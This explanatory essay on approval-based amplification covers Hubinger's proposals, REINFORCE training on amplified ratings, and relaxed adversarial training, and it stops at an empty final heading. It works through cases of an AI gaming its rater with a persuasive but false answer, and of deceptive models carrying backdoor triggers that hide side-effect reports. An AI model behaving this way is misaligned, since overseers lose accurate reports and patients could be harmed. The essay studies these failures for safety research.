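# Approval-based amplification: should a trained agent be motivated by its overseer's ratings?

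## The question and the ideas it depends on

Approval-based amplification is a proposal for training advanced AI systems on human ratings when the work is too hard for an unaided human to rate. The rater gets help from copies of the model being trained. Evan Hubinger analysed the scheme in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Researchers have since disagreed about what the resulting system should care about, particularly whether it should care about the ratings.

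Suppose a model writes a plan for a study of whether a blood-pressure drug also slows memory loss. A human reviewer has an afternoon to rate the plan on a scale from 0 to 1. She can't check all of it herself, so she asks copies of the model for help. One copy works out whether 400 patients are enough, another looks for earlier trials, and a third lists differences between the patient groups, other than the drug, that could explain a result. She reads the answers and gives the plan 0.7. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make it more likely to write plans that she rates highly. If all goes well, after many rounds the model writes better plans, and the reviewer gets better at rating them because the copies that help her have improved too.

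The overseer is whoever or whatever rates the agent's outputs during training. Its score is called a rating, or approval. A human working with copies of the current model, M, is an amplified overseer, which Hubinger writes as Amp(M).

Part of this case already exists. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that learns to write research plans from scores between 0 and 1. A frozen copy of the initial model, rather than a human, gives the scores, using seven general guidelines and a rubric that a language model extracted from a published paper. The grader therefore does not improve as the plan-writer does, whereas a reviewer with up-to-date copies of the model would gain at least something from each improvement.

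Rubrics can also reward the wrong thing. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaperGym* that earlier datasets of this kind draw the question and the grading criteria from the same content, so a model can earn reward by paraphrasing the question. They instead took the question from a paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its method and experiments. Leakage of the criteria fell to 3.7%, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets. Earning reward by paraphrasing is a mild example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

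### Learning from a score

A language model is a network with many adjustable parameters, which determine the probability of each possible output for a given request. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, an outside process assigns it a numerical reward, and an update rule shifts the parameters to make outputs with high rewards more probable. Here, π_θ(p | g) is the probability that a model with parameters θ writes plan p when given research goal g, and r(g, p) is the plan's rating, which serves as the reward. Training adjusts θ to maximize the average of r(g, p) over the goals in the training set and the plans the model writes for them.

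Suppose the model writes two plans for the same goal, and the reviewer rates them 0.8 and 0.3. The update makes the first plan more probable relative to the second and strengthens whatever internal computations produced it. The rating is a multiplier in a calculation done outside the model, so the model need not see the number or have any concept of a rating.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) sorts tasks by where their training signal can come from. A program can count the score in a game of Go. A person can label a picture, or judge how well a system performed. But nobody can judge at a glance whether a city's transit system is well designed, or whether every detail of a large computer network's security is well managed. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale",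 meaning that a single human can neither perform them nor understand them well enough to judge someone else's performance.

One could wait for the results, but Christiano and his co-authors point out that with transit systems, each new data point would then take about ten years. The usual shortcut is to train on something measurable that tends to go along with what we want, such as users' reported satisfaction. They worry that a system trained hard on satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. So they recognized from the start that a system might game its rater, and this was one of their reasons for wanting a better rater.

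The wider field is called scalable oversight, or amplified oversight. Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs, a definition quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists iterated amplification among the field's mechanisms, along with debate between AI systems and AI critics that look for flaws. Developers commonly train language models on ratings from humans (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from other models. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols, such as the amplified ratings in our example, in production.

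### Amplification and distillation

Amplification means strengthening a human judge by giving her copies of the current model to consult. In the transit example, one copy estimates costs, another assesses how well the design serves different groups of residents, others look for risks, and the judge decides how to combine their answers. This arrangement can work even if it is clumsy. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies under human direction do only slightly better than one copy alone, the single copy can still learn from the joint result.

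Distillation, the other half of the method, trains one model to do directly what the slower combination of human and copies does or approves of. The improved model then replaces the old copies, which makes the human more capable again. This cycle repeats, which is why the method is called iterated amplification.

Two versions matter here, and they differ in the signal that passes from the human and her copies to the model.

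- In imitative amplification, the model learns to give the answer that Amp(M) would give. Hubinger notes that with unlimited data, model size and training time this process approaches what Paul Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH": an enormous tree of humans, each of whom can put questions to further humans.
- In approval-based amplification, the model learns to give the answer that Amp(M) rates highest. This version does not in general approach HCH. The idealized tree now has models in it, each maximizing the approval of the human and models below it.

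The second version is attractive because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have written. Its drawback is that the model may produce things no human would have, including things that only look good.

Both versions assume that a human can split a hard question into pieces that are easier to judge than the whole. There is some evidence that models can help people judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which critiques written by a model helped human evaluators find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also reported problems that did not exist. It is less clear whether the assumption holds for difficult research. Experts will disagree about some of the pieces, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats it as an open question how much easier the pieces are to judge than the original task. The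 answer may well vary with the study plan, since a plan for research that closely follows earlier work looks like an easy case and a plan for research in a new field looks like a hard one.

Hubinger's version of the proposal has two further parts. The first is myopic training, which rewards each action only with its immediate rating, not for later results. A recent relative is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which optimizes each action against a human's sense of whether it is generally good. David Lindner of Google DeepMind explained it in an interview with Filan (2025). The second part is relaxed adversarial training, a safety check in which the amplified overseer also estimates how likely the model is to behave catastrophically, and training pushes that estimate down. The search for failures is "relaxed" because, when nobody can construct the exact input that would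 trigger bad behaviour, the searcher may use a pseudo-input, which describes a whole class of such inputs.

### What a trained model aims at

Hubinger splits the problem of getting a safe model into two questions. The first, outer alignment, is whether we would like a model that tried to optimize the training objective. The second, inner alignment, is whether the model we train actually tries to accomplish that objective.

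For the study plans, the outer question is whether we would like a model that tried as hard as it could to get the highest rating the assisted reviewer can give. The inner question is whether her ratings would produce that model or one with a different aim, such as writing long plans with many references because those were rated highly early on. Success on the inner question is worth having only if the answer to the outer question is yes, since otherwise it would give us a model we would not like.

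The dispute also relies on a distinction philosophers draw between wanting something terminally, for its own sake, and wanting it instrumentally, as a means to something else. A student whose terminal aim is to understand chemistry may also want a good mark instrumentally, because it gets her into the advanced course. If someone offers her the exam answers, she has a reason to refuse, because they would get her the mark without the understanding. A student who wants the mark for its own sake doesn't have that reason, though the two may behave identically until someone offers them the answers.

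### Three readings of "trained on ratings"

Someone who describes an agent as trained on ratings may mean any of the following.

- (a) Ratings shape the agent. They determined which computations training strengthened, and the agent may end up wanting anything.
- (b) The agent wants high ratings for their own sake.
- (c) The agent wants what the overseer wants, and treats ratings as evidence of it.

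In the drug study, suppose the model works out that neither the reviewer nor her copies will notice a flaw in one plan that makes healthier patients more likely to end up in the group that takes the drug. The flawed plan seems likely to give a clean result and would be rated 0.95, while a sound plan would be rated 0.8.

An agent that fits (b) submits the flawed plan. It also has an ongoing reason to look for more such flaws, since each one the reviewer misses can get it what it wants. An agent that fits (c) submits the sound plan and tells the reviewer about the gap in her checks. It knows that a 0.95 would be misleading evidence, just as someone who wants a warm room knows not to hold a match to the thermometer. Reading (a) alone predicts neither outcome, because it describes how the agent came about without specifying its aims. It is true of every model trained this way, including those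 that also fit (b) or (c).

Ratings alone may not distinguish (b) from (c). As long as the best plans also get the best ratings, both agents write the same plans and earn the same scores. When the best plan doesn't get the best rating, as with the flawed plan, the agent that exploits the reviewer scores higher, and the update strengthens whatever produced the exploit. Anyone who hopes for (c) therefore has to explain what, besides the size of the rating, would lead training to produce it.

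Two more terms apply to reading (b). A grader is any procedure that scores plans or outputs, such as an amplified overseer. A grader-optimizer is an agent whose final goal is to find plans that some grader scores highly. The grader need not be a person or even exist. For example, the agent could look for plans that Einstein would score highly after a week's thought.

### From 2014 to 2026

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in December 2014 as an alternative to agents that pursue goals of their own in the world. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Taken literally, this rule sounds like (b), but Christiano hoped for an agent that does what its overseer would want, which is closer to (c). Much of the later argument is about whether the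 rule would produce such an agent.

In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published the amplification work, which tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, with a hand-written program in place of the human. Their model learned by imitation, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about ratings. They left turning the amplified system's judgement into a reward for later, though they suspected that many important applications would need it. That same year, Christiano collected his essays on the subject in *Iterated Amplification*, where he remarked that the intuitions behind the scheme might matter more than the scheme.

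The fourth of the eleven proposals in Hubinger's May 2020 survey combined ratings, amplification and relaxed adversarial training. Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee outer alignment, because there was a distinct possibility that models would game the approval signal.

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to approval-based amplification, but only if its designers want the agent to be "terminally motivated" by the ratings it gets from the amplified overseer. That is reading (b), taken as the design goal. He expressly exempts the use of ratings to shape an agent during training, which is reading (a), and his objection doesn't cover an agent that fits (c) either. He argues that an agent of type (b) will search for the rater's mistakes.

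Hubinger's definitions give some reason to think that someone does propose what Turner rejects. If the training objective is the approval of Amp(M), and an inner-aligned model is one that tries to accomplish the training objective, then an inner-aligned model tries to get approval. But a proponent could aim for a model of type (c) and treat the ratings only as a training tool. Turner's condition would then not be met, and the proponent would need to explain how training produces a model of type (c).

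Steven Byrnes (March 2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, rejects amplification as a route to powerful AI but keeps the other half of Christiano's programme, the approval-directed idea. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification.) He compares an agent that maximizes a human's eventual evaluation, and so has reason to manipulate the human, with an agent that judges its plans by the human's present standards, under which "brainwash the supervisor" does badly. His model for the second agent is a person who takes pride in honesty because someone he admires values it, and who would be appalled to win the admired person's approval by a trick. Byrnes thinks something similar might be possible in an AI system with a brain-like design, but says he does not know how to get from the analogy to a safe system.

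## How approval-based amplification trains a model

Training shapes a model's motivations through a long series of small changes to its parameters. In approval-based amplification, each change depends on a question, an answer and a rating.

### One round of training

The alignment researcher William Saunders, posting as William_S (2019), described the algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*. He calls the current model M1. M2 is the amplified system, Amp(M1), which is a human working with copies of M1. Each round has four steps.

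1. M1 receives a question, Y, and produces an answer, X. In the drug study, Y might be "Did the earlier trial show that the drug slows memory loss?" and X might be "Yes. Among patients who finished the trial, those on the drug lost less memory."
2. M2 receives the question "How good is answer X to Y?" The reviewer splits it up. She asks one copy of M1 whether X reports the figures correctly, another how many patients left each group early, and another why they left. It turns out that many patients with fast-failing memory left the drug group because of side effects, which makes the drug look better than it is. She rates X at 0.30.
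3. An update rule called REINFORCE adjusts M1's parameters by the rating times the gradient of the log-probability of X.
4. The adjusted model replaces M1, including the copies that help the reviewer, and the next round begins.

Written out, step 3 is

θ ← θ + α · r(X, Y) · ∇θ log π_θ(X | Y)

As before, θ is the parameters and r is the rating. The new symbol, α, is a small number that sets the step size. The last term is the direction of change in θ that raises the probability of X fastest. Because r multiplies the step, an answer rated 0.90 moves the parameters three times as far as it would if rated 0.30. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, noted in the comments on Saunders's post that REINFORCE is the standard method when nobody can differentiate the reward. That applies here because M2 contains a human, and no formula shows how her rating would change if the answer changed slightly,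 but REINFORCE needs only the rating itself.

On average, the rule follows the gradient of the expected rating. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient of Σ π(X | Y) r(X, Y) over all possible answers equals the average of r(X, Y) ∇log π(X | Y) over the answers the model samples. This derivation treats the ratings as fixed, so the copies of M1 inside M2 have to stay frozen during an update. Otherwise the gradient would also push those copies towards whatever sub-answers raise the rating.

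Saunders at first didn't see why, in step 4, a model that learns to choose better moves in an Atari game should make the system better at judging moves. His answer is that judging a move can involve searching for something, such as the most useful facts about the move's consequences. A model can learn to find these facts from ratings of how useful its earlier ones were. In the drug study, the reviewer might ask a copy for the fact about the trial that is most relevant to answer X. As training makes the copies better at finding such facts, her ratings of X should improve too.

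Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions must cover the sub-questions as well as the questions people care about. Rating every answer would take far too much of the human's time, so they trained a second model to predict her part in the process. Hubinger suggests that M could instead stand in for her in a fixed share of cases, or more often when it is confident.

### One reward for a whole answer

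Reinforcement learning usually deals with long sequences of actions. A chess player who loses on move 60 has to work out which earlier moves were at fault, which is called credit assignment. Shah asked why anyone would want methods for handling this here, where each answer gets one rating immediately and nothing later counts. Paul Christiano replied that the model still has to output words one at a time, so the algorithm still needs REINFORCE, but that the problem could be called "contextual bandits" instead. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent picks one of several levers and gets the payout immediately. In a contextual bandit, it also receives some information before it picks. Here the question is the information, the answer is the lever and the rating is the payout.

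Shah then described the process word by word. The state is the question plus the answer so far, and each action appends one word. The action that ends the answer receives the overseer's rating as its reward, and every other action receives zero. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so plain REINFORCE multiplies every word's gradient by the same final rating. A careful sentence about side effects therefore gets the same credit as a careless one about dosage in the same answer. Christiano's version also subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected rating, from the actual rating to make the updates less noisy.

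Christiano added that the overseer could converse with an assistant while she works out the rating, which would make the problem ordinary reinforcement learning with many steps. Shah took this to be recursive reward modeling, a closely related method that Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In this method, an agent trained on an easier task helps the user evaluate the next agent. The user's feedback trains a reward model, and the next agent learns to maximize that model's output. Leike and colleagues describe this as iterated amplification with reward modeling instead of imitation.

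They also warn that the breakdown of the evaluation must cover every aspect of the outcome. If it leaves one out, the new agent might optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction.

### Three possible answers

Suppose the reviewer never asks who left the trial early. M1 has three possible answers to the question about the trial. The sound answer is that the trial can't settle the matter, the vague answer is that more research would be welcome, and the false answer is the confident "yes" from step 1. Because the reviewer doesn't know who left, the false answer looks excellent to her, and she rates it 0.95.

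| Answer | Probability | Rating | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.047 |
| Vague | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.058 |
| Persuasive but false | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.011 |

The logits are three adjustable numbers, one for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. The mean rating is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.7325. The gradient of that mean with respect to an answer's logit is the answer's probability times the amount by which its rating exceeds the mean. For the sound answer, this is 0.70 × (0.80 − 0.7325), or about 0.047.

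Early on, training seems to be going well. With a learning rate of 1, one exact update raises the sound answer's probability from 0.70 to about 0.72. The false answer's probability falls from 0.0500 to 0.0495, because its logit rises by less than the sound answer's. Nearly all of the sound answer's gain comes from the vague answer.

The false answer's probability still approaches 1 eventually. Its rating stays above the mean as long as any other answer has some probability, so its logit rises at every update. The sound answer's logit rises only while the mean is below that answer's rating of 0.80. The mean passes 0.80 once the false answer is more than twice as likely as the vague one, and the sound answer's logit falls from then on. With the same learning rate, the sound answer's probability peaks at about 0.93 after roughly 90 updates, and the false answer overtakes it around the 200th.

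Actual training is noisier because it works from sampled answers. If M1 produces the vague answer, plain REINFORCE raises that answer's logit by 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375. With the mean rating as a baseline, the same sample lowers the logit by about 0.17, though the average update over many samples is the same with or without the baseline. In a run of ordinary length, a false answer that starts with a probability of one in a million may never come up, but one that starts at one in twenty will come up often.

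The ratings can also change between rounds. Suppose that in the next one a copy of M1 points out the patients who left, and the reviewer lowers the false answer's rating to 0.30. At the starting probabilities, the mean is now 0.70 and the gradients are +0.07 for the sound answer, −0.05 for the vague one and −0.02 for the false one. The same update rule now works against the false answer. A lot therefore depends on whether M2 catches such errors. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, worried in the same discussion that long training would find errors it misses.

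### Where the two schemes lead

Imitative amplification tends towards HCH because its ideal end point is a model that gives the same answers as a human consulting that model. Replacing the model with what it imitates gives a tree of humans who consult other humans, and so on. If each person asks three sub-questions, the tenth level below the top has 59,049 people. Hubinger argues for the safety of HCH on the grounds that the tree contains only humans, whose behaviour the designers can control, so all the optimization should come from people. He accepts that those people might still carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

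Approval-based amplification unrolls differently. If M_n is the model after n rounds, then in the ideal case

M_n(Y) = the answer X that gets the highest rating from Amp(M_{n−1})

Each new model maximizes the approval of a human who consults the previous model, going back to the start of training. The result is a tree of humans interspersed with approval-maximizing models.

If HCH did the rating, the limit would be a model that gives the answers HCH would rate highest. Here, though, the rater's helpers also learned from ratings, and their mistakes can reach her through their sub-answers. Suppose she does remember to ask how many patients left the trial. The copy that replies learned to give whatever reply an earlier reviewer, with weaker helpers, would have rated highest. If that reviewer preferred tidy numbers and couldn't check them, the copy may now give a tidy wrong number. Leike and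 colleagues consider it an important open question whether such errors accumulate from one agent to the next or training can dampen them.

Showing that the tree is safe would require analysing models at every level, each maximizing the approval of a different subtree. This adds to Hubinger's doubt that outer alignment can be guaranteed. Even without a proof, the tree could still behave well if the humans in it are hard to fool.

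One possible fix is for the human, with her helpers, to work out what she would have answered before she looks at the model's answer and rates how close it comes. If she follows this procedure faithfully, she gives the top rating to the answer she would have given, and the limit is again HCH. In the drug example, she would have written something like the sound answer, so the confident "yes" would score badly however persuasive it was.

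Hubinger mentions this possibility in a footnote, but he has elsewhere been sceptical that it avoids the gaming problem. The human still reads the model's answer before she rates it, and reading it may change her judgment, for example by convincing her that a clever answer is what she meant all along. Even if the repair works, it has the drawback that an answer better than hers loses points for being different. People drawn to ratings because they want a model to find plans no human would have written would lose that advantage.

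### Are the two schemes really different?

Saunders argued that imitation and training on ratings differ less than they seem to. He claimed that, with unlimited computation, training on ratings doesn't change which tasks the system can do or radically change how it does them. His version of imitation starts with M1's answer and samples further answers. M2 rates each of them, and the algorithm makes the best one, X*, more probable. Given perfect distillation, this procedure and REINFORCE both converge to the answer that M2 rates highest. In the drug example, both would therefore end with the false answer if the ratings never changed.

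Shah and Wei Dai objected that this isn't imitation. Shah thought it looked like reinforcement learning that combines random search with gradient steps, since the same algorithm could run with any other reward in place of M2's rating. He said that imitating M2 would mean collecting M2's own answers to many questions and training M1 on the resulting pairs. Wei Dai's objection was about safety, because M2 might deliberately consider only a few answers if a wider search seems dangerous, and a model that imitates M2 should limit its search too.

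They are right about what imitation means, but Saunders's reply shows that part of his claim still holds. He had in mind a human who may use any method to reach an answer, including a search over all possible outputs for the one that M2 would rate highest. A model that imitates her faithfully will return the same answer, with the same flaws. She could follow instructions to search only a little, but Saunders thought it might be hard to keep the system capable under such a rule, and people would first have to work out what kind of limited search is safe.

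The difference between imitation and approval therefore depends on how the human answers questions. If she reasons in small steps, a faithful imitator will give the false "yes" only if she would have made that mistake herself. If hard questions can be answered only by searching for whatever looks best, imitation has the same problem as approval. Training on ratings involves that search by design, even for questions she could have answered without it.

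Saunders also saw practical differences between imitation and REINFORCE when computation is limited. A model can learn faster by imitation when it has good human examples to start from, and imitation may produce fewer surprises. REINFORCE may work better when the examples are poor or hard to reproduce exactly. Saunders was most optimistic about combining the two methods depending on the situation, but he cautioned that repeated updates could move the model's behaviour far from that of the original human demonstrators. Designers might want to limit this drift.

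### Why use ratings at all?

If imitation has the better-understood limit, why choose ratings? Christiano (2017) described an early version of the ratings approach in slides on "bootstrapping reward functions". An expert trains a weak reinforcement learner, then works with it and thinks for longer to find better decisions, and the cycle repeats.

The most common argument is that judging work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume this for many of the tasks people care about. They compare it to finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, which can take exponential time with known methods, whereas checking a proposed trip is quick. They make an exception for yes-or-no answers, which are about as hard to judge as to produce, though they think judging becomes easier again once the user also asks for an explanation.

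The comparison with round trips is imperfect because anyone can check a trip by following it, and a persuasive explanation doesn't make a bad trip pass. In the drug example, the reviewer rates the false answer highly because its explanation is good and she doesn't know what is missing from it.

Christiano's *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, argues that imitation also breaks down when the imitator can't match what it is copying. It imagines a human teaching a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the human does. People want the robot to succeed slowly, but under many natural measures of similarity, the best imitation is to fail every time. A robot that always fails matches the human 5% of the time, whereas one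 that always succeeds slowly never matches her, because she never demonstrates a slow success.

Amplification makes this problem more pressing. Each round strengthens the system that M1 has to copy, while the size of M1's network may stay the same. Eventually M2 will write analyses that M1 can't reproduce, and M1's closest imitation may share little more than their vocabulary. Ratings avoid this by rewarding M1 for the best answer it can produce. Alternatively, the overseer could simplify her answers until M1 can copy them, but then someone has to find the right level of difficulty in each round.

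Christiano's example also weakens the main safety argument for imitation, which is that an imitator never does anything its user wouldn't do. An imperfect imitator might, depending on how it approximates behavior it can't reproduce exactly. Cohen and Hutter (2025) still defend imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they consider six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten human extinction, and explain why they think each one is wrong. One of the six comes from Christiano, and another from Hubinger and his co-authors.

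Ratings also made experiments with people easier. Ought, a research organization that ran such experiments, originally had participants split a task into parts, complete them and combine the results. In March 2019 it switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that under the original method, any interesting task required an extremely large tree of work. If experts can already produce good answers, people also don't need to rebuild those answers from small pieces. And a model that can't copy a demonstration exactly needs an evaluation to measure how far off it is, because the demonstration doesn't provide that measure.

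The saving was smaller than Ought had hoped. In its new set-up, a judge who could read only 650 characters questioned two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, about a music review. Each question could start another round with another judge. One tree of rounds ran for more than two months without reaching an answer. By then, 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments. Ought said at the time that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably.

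Hubinger considers two kinds of competitiveness: whether a team could afford to train a model this way, and whether the model would then be good enough for the jobs people want done. He doesn't reach a firm conclusion on either. Ratings should carry more information than a simple automatic measure of similarity, which could make training more efficient. But a similarity measure computed by a strong language model could also be informative, and easier to differentiate. Models trained for approval might also develop obscure internals that hide how they game the ratings, which would make it harder for them to pass the catastrophe check.

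HCH can only do what trees of people can do, so imitation will fall short if hard problems need flashes of insight that such trees can't replicate. Approval-maximizing models could go further, producing ideas that are either better than any human's or merely convincing. Hubinger expects worthless ideas to be easy to spot when they fail quickly. When they take years to fail, as a worthless drug for memory loss would, the system may look much better than it is for a long time.

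### What researchers have tried

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues used only imitation, but one of their five tasks illustrates the training loop. The model received a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and had to predict where an item x ends up after many applications of the rule. To find the result of ten applications, the program standing in for the human queried a copy of the model for the result of five, then queried it again for five more starting from there. The model was trained to give the final answer directly. Training began with 8-item problems and moved to larger ones whenever the model predicted at least 85% of the answers correctly.

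Across the five tasks, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split up the questions, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples. This is good evidence that the loop can be stable even though the training target changes as the model improves. But the program always split the questions sensibly, and the experiments couldn't show whether people can do the same with real problems.

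A later project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), came closer to the approval version. A model summarizes pieces of a book and then summarizes the summaries, and human feedback trains it at each level. The model's own lower-level summaries help a person judge the higher-level ones. The paper presents this as an instance of iterated amplification, with two differences. The way of splitting the task is fixed in advance, whereas a human in the full scheme would choose her own sub-questions and could ask about anything. Training also starts with the smallest pieces instead of using the whole tree.

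Nobody appears to have published a run of the full approval-based scheme, in which a human picks the sub-questions, her assisted ratings serve as the reward, the improved model replaces her helpers each round, and a catastrophe check runs alongside. Researchers have mostly worked on the parts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats getting a good oversight signal and training on it as separate problems, and suggests that existing reinforcement learning may be enough for the training. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls results on the signal "promising but mixed". For example, CriticGPT, a model that criticizes other models' output, did better than individual humans, but a human working with it did no better than the AI alone.

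Ought (2020) tested the rating step on its own, with people in every role. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Other participants then each judged one step of the argument without seeing the rest, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Without evidence, participants guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims. With two levels of evidence, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, accepting 10 of the 24 true ones and 1 of the 25 false ones.

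Those figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the settings for combining judgements after seeing the results. With other settings, accuracy fell to 59% or 55%. To study the errors, the researchers used a setting that let nine false claims through. In eight of the nine, the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, the same mistake the reviewer makes when she forgets to ask who left the trial.

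## Relaxed adversarial training, the safety check the proposal relies on

A model can earn high ratings on every question in training and still do something terrible in a situation that training never included. Suppose the model in the drug study answers honestly until its input contains a licence for the drug with the regulator's digital signature, and then starts hiding reports of side effects. The reviewer never sees this happen, because the drug has no licence yet and only the regulator can produce the signature.

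Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training for cases like this. Hubinger developed the idea in detail in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), while doing research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance. Hubinger then added it to both imitative and approval-based amplification in his 2020 survey.

The check covers only behaviour that Christiano calls unacceptable. He draws the line so that people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward, and so that it doesn't make a hard problem much harder. An honest mistake about how many patients a trial needs is therefore acceptable, as is a useless answer, but hiding side effects is not.

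### The gap in ordinary adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary (a person or a program) searches for inputs on which the model fails, and the developers train the model on those inputs. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied this method for high-stakes settings, where one bad action could be a catastrophe. They tested it on a system meant to continue stories without describing injuries. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that the trained classifiers remained somewhat vulnerable to the same method of attack used in training.

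A long clean record helps less than one might expect. Suppose a model behaves acceptably for n steps in training and then runs for m steps in use. Assume that it meets the same mix of inputs in both, that the steps are independent, and that every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start. Hubinger's 2019 post gives the chance of at least one unacceptable action in use as

m / (m + n + 1)

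After a million steps without a failure, the chance of a failure is about 0.1% over the next thousand steps but about 50% over the next million. A disaster is much less likely if it requires several separate failures.

A deceptive model would break the assumption that training and use look the same, because it would search its input for signs of whether it is being trained or used. In Christiano's example, a model misbehaves only when it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. The model would pass every ordinary test, because the adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the misbehavior, while the model only has to multiply two numbers to recognize the factors. Hubinger adds that a date, such as the year 2030, would also work as a trigger.

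Hubinger and others have since built a "sleeper agent", a model designed to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024, as described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Hubinger's team found that adversarial training could even strengthen this behaviour.

### Describing an input instead of constructing it

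Christiano's remedy is to let the adversary describe an input, using a "pseudo-input", instead of producing the input itself. In the drug example, the adversary could offer "an input that contains a validly signed licence for the drug", even though nobody can write such an input yet.

The amplified overseer can't run the model on such an input, so she has to estimate the risk of unacceptable behaviour some other way. For example, her helpers might find a part of the network that verifies signatures and trace how its result affects what the model reports. Training then changes the model to lower her estimate.

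Christiano wants it to remain easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the model would misbehave, if any exists. A richer language for descriptions helps the adversary, but it also allows descriptions on which every model fails. Hubinger's example is "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". Because the description includes the failure, safe and dangerous models both fail on it, and the result gives training no direction. Under Christiano's approach, the adversary may describe what an input contains but may not stipulate that the model responds badly.

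### Hubinger's formal version

Hubinger writes the scheme with the following symbols.

- X is the set of possible inputs, and A is the set of possible actions, which for a language model are its outputs.
- M: X → A is the model, a function that takes an input and returns an action. 𝓜 is the set of all possible models.
- Amp: 𝓜 → 𝓜 is amplification, which turns M into Amp(M). The result also counts as a model because it answers questions.
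- X_pseudo is the set of allowed pseudo-inputs. Each member, α, is a test that any input x either passes or fails.
- Adv(M) is the adversary's choice. To get it, the designers ask Amp(M) for a pseudo-input on which M is particularly likely to recommend something unacceptable.
- C(M, α) is the checker. It equals 1 if Amp(M) judges M to be unacceptable on α, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty in training is then

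L_M = C(M, Adv(M))

Hubinger saw two weaknesses in this version. It relies heavily on someone choosing X_pseudo well, and it penalizes a model equally for a failure that is almost certain to come up and for one that almost certainly won't. He therefore replaced the yes-or-no verdict with probabilities. Here P_M(A | B) stands for the answer Amp(M) gives when someone asks how probable A is, given B, and "deploy" stands for the mix of inputs the model will meet in use. C(M, x) now means that M behaves unacceptably on the particular input x. The new penalty is

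L_M = P_M(α(x) | x ∼ deploy) · P_M(C(M, x) | α(x), x ∼ deploy), where α = Adv(M)

The first factor is the chance that M encounters an input fitting the description, and the second is the chance that M misbehaves on such an input.

Suppose the overseer thinks that 20% of inputs in use will contain a signed licence, and that the model would hide side effects on 60% of those. The penalty for this description is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. For inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048, she might estimate 0.1% and 90%, which gives a penalty of 0.0009. A good adversary will therefore propose the licence. If training cuts the 60% to 1%, the penalty for the licence falls to 0.002, and the adversary should then propose whichever description has the highest penalty.

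This version is also less sensitive to the choice of X_pseudo. The adversary may now propose "an input that makes M want to kill everyone", and a safe model can still pass if the overseer thinks such an input is extremely unlikely to occur.

Each product is the probability that an input both fits the description and leads to unacceptable behaviour. It can't exceed the total probability of unacceptable behaviour, and it will be lower if the model also misbehaves on inputs that don't fit the description. If the model hides side effects on 1% of inputs without a licence, the true total in the example is 0.128. Hubinger thought a product would equal the total only if its description fitted exactly the inputs on which the model misbehaves. A commenter on his post pointed out that the description only has to cover all of those inputs and can cover others too.

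With this correction, the adversary could always propose "any input at all", which covers everything, and the overseer would then have to estimate the total risk without help. Hubinger considers dropping the adversary for this reason and asking the overseer directly, but he gives two reasons to keep it. The designers can use X_pseudo to make the adversary present its case in a form that is easy to check. They can also train the adversary separately, rewarding it for descriptions of inputs on which the overseer thinks misbehaviour is likely.

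### Is it harder to propose a trigger than to recognise one?

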